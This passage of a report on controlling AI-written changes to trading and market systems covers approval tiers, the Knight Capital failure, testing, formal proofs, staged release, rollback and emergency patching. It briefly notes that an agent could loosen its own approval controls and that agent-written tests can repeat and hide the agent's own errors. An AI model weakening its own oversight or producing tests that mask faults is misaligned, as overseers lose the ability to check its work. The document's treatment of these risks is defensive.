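| Updates to outside components | Limit | Only in systems that don't handle orders or payments |
| Security patches to trading systems | Refuse | Keep reviewers on call so that urgent patches wait minutes, not days |
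| Tidying of code that handles orders | Refuse | A mistake could change behaviour, so the change may be material |
| Matching rules, risk checks and settlement calculations | Refuse | They need experts in the market as well as in the code |
| Production settings | Refuse | A score built for code may not recognise the risk |
| Approval rules, required tests and the choice of AI reviewer | Refuse | An agent could otherwise loosen its own controls |

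The strongest of these conditions is that the compiled program is identical, because it doesn't rely on anyone predicting the change's effects. If the machine will run the same instructions, the change can't affect trading.

The author of a change should never decide which row it belongs to. At Ona, separate software classifies every change, so that engineers can't call their own work low risk. A change that fits two rows should follow the stricter one, and a person should review any change that fits none.

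The firm should decide in advance what will make it stop approving changes automatically. Vercel planned to end its experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual level. A market operator should be stricter and suspend automatic approval for a whole type of change after one incident, until someone has found the cause. It should also start as Vercel did, by letting the software label changes for several weeks while people still approve everything. It should then compare the labels with the reviewers' decisions.

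Caps matter because easier approval brings more changes. In the four weeks after Ona introduced its policy, its engineers merged 4,149 pull requests, compared with 1,316 in the four weeks before, with almost the same number of people. Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so the policy may not explain the whole increase. But a firm whose tests and monitoring were adequate for the old volume may find them inadequate for three times as many changes.

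Experts should read a random sample of the changes the software approves, because some faults cause no incident for months. If the software approves 400 changes a month and experts read one in 20, they read 20. That is too few to estimate how often a rare fault occurs, but enough to notice that an agent has started making a new kind of edit or that the rules allow changes nobody meant them to allow.

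A person should decide when a release goes to a live market system, even if every change in it was approved automatically, because the changes will be running together for the first time, perhaps on an unusually busy market day.

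## Testing, staged release and reversal

Even if an approved code change works as its reviewers expected, leaving it off one machine can cause heavy losses, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, stopped when a running count of shares traded showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop, and did not retest the function. Knight left Power Peg on its live servers, where it was unused but could still run.

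In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the technician's work.

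On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15bn of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460m.

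Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, because the old version was harmless only while no flagged orders were arriving.

### Which controls would have stopped it

| Control | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the new code | Little, because the new code worked, though a reviewer might have objected to reusing the flag |
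| Installing in stages | None. Knight did this, but the programme's orders began only on 1 August |
| Limit on order prices | None. Knight had one, but it didn't cover these orders |
| Second check of every server | Finds the missing code before trading starts |
| Alerts that staff act on | A chance to fix the fault before the market opens |
| Comparing orders that leave the router with those that enter it | Reveals the excess orders almost at once |
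| Position limit that blocks orders | Stops the trading early |
| Clear instructions on when to disconnect | Shortens the 45 minutes |

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Software can now do this check by computing the label of the revision on each server and comparing it with the label of the approved revision. The release gate should require a match on every server.

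Knight also had warnings. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen lagged and did not display limits.

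Comparing the orders that enter a router with those that leave it is especially useful because it can reveal a fault before anyone knows the cause. The 212 orders led to almost 19,000 trades each on average, which is plainly wrong whatever the code was supposed to do.

### Three tests for an AI-written change

In a replay test, a firm feeds recorded orders to the old and new versions of a system and compares the results. For example, if the new version fixes a matching engine that wrongly sent traders to the back of the queue when they reduced an order, the results should differ only when someone reduces an order.

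One difference can cause many others, though. If the new version gives a trade to one buyer and the old version gives it to another, different orders are left waiting, and later trades may differ. The team can avoid this by resetting both versions before each message to the list of waiting orders recorded at that point. Suppose a day's replay produces 1,200 differences, of which 1,188 occur when a trader reduces an order. An expert then has to explain only the other 12.

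A replay of recorded orders covers only what has already happened. Before 1 August, Knight had no live orders from the new programme to record, so its testers would have had to invent some. A replay also can't show how traders would have reacted to different results.

A conformance test checks that a broker's system works correctly with an exchange's. Article 6 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires one before each material update. The test must verify that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic and properly handles the exchange's data. To test the fix to early closing times, the exchange's test system could announce an early close, and the broker would check that the algorithm finishes in time. But an algorithm that buys twice what the client wanted could still pass, because each order is valid as far as the exchange can tell.

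A volume test checks that the system can keep up on an extremely busy day. Article 10 of RTS 6 requires tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Suppose a risk check takes 8 microseconds per order, so it can handle 125,000 orders a second, and the recent peak was 50,000. An agent adds a lookup that raises the time to 12 microseconds. The check can now handle about 83,000 orders a second, which is enough for any recent day but not for the test at 100,000. After ten seconds at the test rate, a new order would wait two seconds.

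Volume tests are part of a firm's yearly self-assessment, so a change an agent makes in February might not undergo one until December. The firm should run one before releasing any change that could slow order handling. It should also base the test on its busiest second, because a daily total can hide short bursts.

### Why the code's author should not write all the tests

An agent that gets a rule wrong in its code will probably repeat the mistake in its tests. *AI and the Essential Human in the Loop* (Sharovatov, 2026) describes how the mistake can then spread when the tests pass, AI-written documentation presents the error as intended behavior, and the next agent builds on it.

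Sharovatov also reports a trial at Apex Fintech Solutions, which clears trades for other firms. Apex gave Claude Code one workflow (opening an account, placing a trade and producing the client's statement) and asked for full test coverage. The tool finished in under a minute. After reviewing the tests, Apex kept 35 and, according to the article, cut 65%.

That percentage is exact only if the tool wrote 100 tests, but the article gives the total as "100+" in one place and "hundreds" in another. If there were 300, Apex cut 88%. Sharovatov works for Qase, whose test-management software Apex uses. The article doesn't compare the AI's tests with tests written by people or report whether the 35 remaining tests found any faults.

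About 40% of the tool's output was duplicated, which wastes time but is easy to remove. The missing tests matter more than the number cut, because the tool wrote none for regulatory requirements and few for security. Someone who reads only the tests provided could easily miss that gap, so reviewers have to start from the rules and look for a test of each one.

Agents can write most of the test code. Once a market expert has listed the most important cases, a second agent can add tests from the rulebook without seeing the new code.

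### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Tests cover only the cases that someone runs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, applied it to continuous trading, in which an exchange tries to match each order as soon as it arrives. They required three properties:

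- Positive bid-ask spread. After each step, every waiting buyer's price is below every waiting seller's price, since otherwise two of them should have traded.
- Price-time priority. A waiting order trades only if every order ahead of it, by price and then by time of arrival, trades in full.
- Conservation. The engine doesn't lose, invent or alter orders. A partly filled order keeps its price and arrival time, and its size falls by exactly the amount traded.

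Suppose Ana is waiting to buy 50 shares at $10.02. Ben and Cara each want 80 at $10.01, and Ben's order arrived before Cara's. A seller then offers 100 shares at $10.00 or better. Ana must get 50 and Ben 50, and Ben must keep his place in the queue for his remaining 30. Giving any of Ben's 50 to Cara would break price-time priority. If the engine stopped after Ana's trade, a seller at $10.00 would be waiting alongside a buyer at $10.01, which breaks the first property. Moving Ben behind Cara would break conservation.

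Garg and Sarswat proved that, for any sequence of orders, the three properties allow essentially only one set of matches. They also proved that their own matching program has all three properties, and software checked every step of both proofs. An exchange can therefore run its recorded orders through the proven program and compare the matches with its own. Any mismatch means the exchange's engine broke at least one of the properties. Garg and Sarswat ran this check on real data from an exchange.

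The first version of the checker took a few days to process ten million orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, later built one that takes a couple of minutes, which is fast enough to use before each release. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, built similar checkers for auctions that collect orders and match them all at once.

A proof does not establish that the exchange chose the right properties. A closing auction that shares out stock in proportion to order size would fail a check for time priority, even if it followed its rulebook. An engineer can also translate the rules incorrectly. Garg and Sarswat's 2022 model has only buy, sell and delete instructions. If the engineer represented a reduced order as a deletion followed by a new order, the trader would lose their place in the queue. The proof would still hold, but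 the checker would pass the defect that the agent had reported.

Market experts therefore have to approve the specification. They can't simply copy it from official rules, because regulators' guidelines are usually incomplete and may contradict one another, as *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) points out. Besides reading the formal statements, experts should see what the specification implies in specific cases, such as what happens to Ben's other 30 shares, because programmers in the experiment on AI-written assertions recognised wrong ones only about half the time.

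AI can reduce the work of preparing a proof. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate ordinary code into a formal model. A reasoning engine then either proves a property or finds an input that breaks it. The case studies include order expiry on the London Stock Exchange and a netting engine, which offsets what firms owe each other. The researchers work for the company that makes the system. The proofs apply to the translated model, so a mistranslation could hide a defect in the real code.

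Nor does a proof cover the installation. Knight could have proved its new code correct and still have missed the eighth server.

### Test environments, trading limits and the kill function

Article 7 of RTS 6 requires firms to test trading systems in an environment separate from production. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate quotes on Monday morning. Firms should therefore keep test data out of live systems, and agents that work in the test environment shouldn't have credentials for production.

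Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, Article 8 requires it to set limits on:

- how many financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of its positions
- how many venues it sends orders to.

These limits can start low. On its first day, a new revision might trade the shares of five companies on one exchange and hold no more than $500,000 of stock. If a fault took it to that limit and prices then moved 10% against it, the firm would lose $50,000. The limit works even if nobody foresaw the fault, provided that the limit is enforced outside the code being released.

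Article 15 adds controls on every order, including limits on price, size and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must disable the system until a designated staff member turns it back on. RTS 6 didn't exist in 2012 and wouldn't have covered Knight's American business, but a throttle that tripped after 1,000 trades for one customer order would have stopped the router early in the 45 minutes.

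Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. It cannot undo completed trades, and cancelling orders achieves little if the algorithm keeps sending more. The firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down, which Article 14 requires it to do without causing disorder in the market. An abrupt stop can also expose the firm to a fall in the price, for example if the algorithm has bought shares but not yet made the futures trade that offsets them. Staff should rehearse both the shutdown and what they will do with the remaining positions.

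### Releasing a change gradually

A new version can first run in parallel with the old one. It receives the same live data and makes the same kinds of decisions, but its orders go to a log instead of an exchange. This tests it on current market data, which a replay can't do. It doesn't show how the market would respond to its orders, and somebody must make sure that those orders can't reach an exchange.

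In a gradual rollout, the new version then takes a small share of the real work. Suppose a broker's router handles a million orders a day, and the new version mishandles one order in 10,000. With 1% of the orders, it will mishandle about one a day, compared with 100 a day after a full release. The broker may need several days to notice the fault, but the harm stays small.

Staged rollout creates its own risk because two versions run side by side. At Knight Capital, the same flag meant one thing in the new code and another in the old. Reviewers should check that both versions treat every shared message and setting the same way. If a change needs a new flag, the old version should reject that flag.

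The first stage must also include the kind of order the change affects. Knight installed its code over several days, but the new programme had not started, so Knight could learn little in that time about how the code would handle the programme's orders.

A single matching engine is much harder to change gradually, because it needs all the orders for a stock in one place to rank them by price and time. If an exchange sent 1% of a stock's orders to a new engine, those orders would be in a separate queue. A seller there might get $10.00 while a buyer in the main queue was offering $10.02.

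An exchange that uses several matching engines can move a few thinly traded shares to the new version first, keeping all orders for each share on the same engine. These shares won't test the new version under heavy load, however. An exchange with only one engine has to rely more on replay, parallel running and weekend rehearsals with its members, then switch everything while the market is closed. A standby copy protects against hardware failure, but it will have the same software defect if it runs the same revision.

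### Why rollback can fail

Returning to the previous revision is simple if the new one has left nothing behind. Market systems rarely meet that condition for long.

Suppose a new matching engine stores prices to four decimal places instead of two. By mid-morning, thousands of waiting orders have prices such as $10.0125. The old engine may be unable to read them, or it may round them to $10.01 and change who is first in the queue. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the change into three releases:

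1. The engine can read both formats but still writes the old one.
2. It starts to write the new format. If this goes wrong, the firm can return to the first release, which can read everything.
3. Once the firm no longer needs a way back, it removes the old format.

An agent asked to "add four-decimal prices" might do all of this in one pull request. Reviewers should ask whether the previous revision could read the data the new one will write.

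Rollback also doesn't undo completed trades. Sharovatov recommends that one revert or one restored snapshot should be enough to undo any change an AI makes. A firm can achieve that for test scripts and much ordinary software. But restoring a matching engine's 9:30 snapshot at 10:00 would erase the record of half an hour of trades without cancelling anyone's obligation to pay.

Rollback can also fail because something outside the system has changed, as happened at Knight when customers' flagged orders reached the old code. Staff usually need to stop the faulty system before deciding whether to roll back.

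The release plan should state what will trigger a halt, who can order one, and the last moment at which rollback is safe. For an exchange, that moment might be 8 a.m., when members start to send orders. If a fault appeared later, staff would stop trading and correct it in a new revision. They should rehearse the rollback on a test system that contains orders and data from the new version.

### Emergency changes and the patching rush

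Testing and staged release take time that a firm may not have. In an emergency change, people shorten the process because they judge delay more dangerous than a less thorough check. AI has made such decisions more common by finding security flaws faster than many firms can patch them.

PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, had both a slow security fix and a rushed release in 2026. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of a memory fault in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The team made decisions by consensus, feared releasing the wrong fix and had no proof that attackers could use the flaw, so the work stalled repeatedly over months.

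On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The fix then became the foundation's top security priority, but it took ten weeks. Details leaked just before the planned release, and the team published its patches a day early, on 21 October.

Attackers had made their first known attempts on 17 October (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). Many operators spent that day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).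 A firm that keeps a list of the software on every server can answer those questions in minutes.

The expected wave of break-ins did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credited the early, confidential distribution of patches to large web hosts, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that patching the PHP flaws had led to limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the patching for an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November, when some patched systems did "not come back up". The agency referred only to scheduled maintenance.

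The other outages that month are weaker evidence against hurried patching. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments but did not link it to a patch. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer, so a slow rollout can miss a fault too. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked.

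Whether to delay a security patch for more testing depends on how the expected benefit of testing compares with the risk of waiting. Suppose another day of testing would cut the chance that a patch causes a $10 million outage from 5% to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by $400,000. If attackers have a 2% chance of breaking in during that day and doing $50 million of damage, waiting adds an expected loss of $1 million, so the firm should patch at once. If the system has no connection to the internet and the chance of a break-in is 0.1%, waiting adds only $50,000, so the firm should test.

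While people test a patch, the firm can often disconnect the exposed part, block the dangerous type of request or switch off one feature. Taking a matching engine offline at midday would halt the market, but isolating it until trading closes may be safe.

### A shortened process for emergencies

In the UK regulator's figures, few emergency changes caused a new incident, which suggests that a shorter process is not necessarily reckless. However, the process must be in place before the emergency. The times below are examples.

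1. One named person decides. This person is on call, has a named deputy and did not write the patch. They record why waiting is more dangerous than acting.
2. The decider considers a temporary measure first, such as disconnecting part of the system, and uses a patch only if that isn't enough.
3. An engineer other than the author reads the patch. The team replays the last hour of orders and confirms that it can stop the system. Agents can prepare the patch and run the replay.
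4. The team installs the patch on one server first if the system allows it, then checks the revision on all of them.
5. The decider's emergency authority ends after four hours. Extending it takes a second person's agreement.
6. Within five working days, the usual experts complete every review and test that the team skipped.

The PHP security team has begun to replace consensus with majority decisions, which should prevent another long stall. In a live incident, even a vote may be too slow, so one person should decide after hearing any objections. For a trading firm under RTS 6, that person should be someone senior management has designated to review and authorise material changes, because RTS 6 has no emergency exception to those duties.

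If the team misses the five-day deadline, the release gate should block other changes to the system, and a senior executive should have to explain the delay. Software should not remove the patch automatically, because that would reopen the flaw. If the full review finds a problem, the team writes a better fix and releases it through the normal process.

The firm should also count its emergency changes. Teams under pressure will be tempted to call ordinary work urgent, especially if an agent has the code ready and the normal queue is two weeks long. If one change in ten goes through the emergency process, the firm probably needs more reviewers or fewer proposals.
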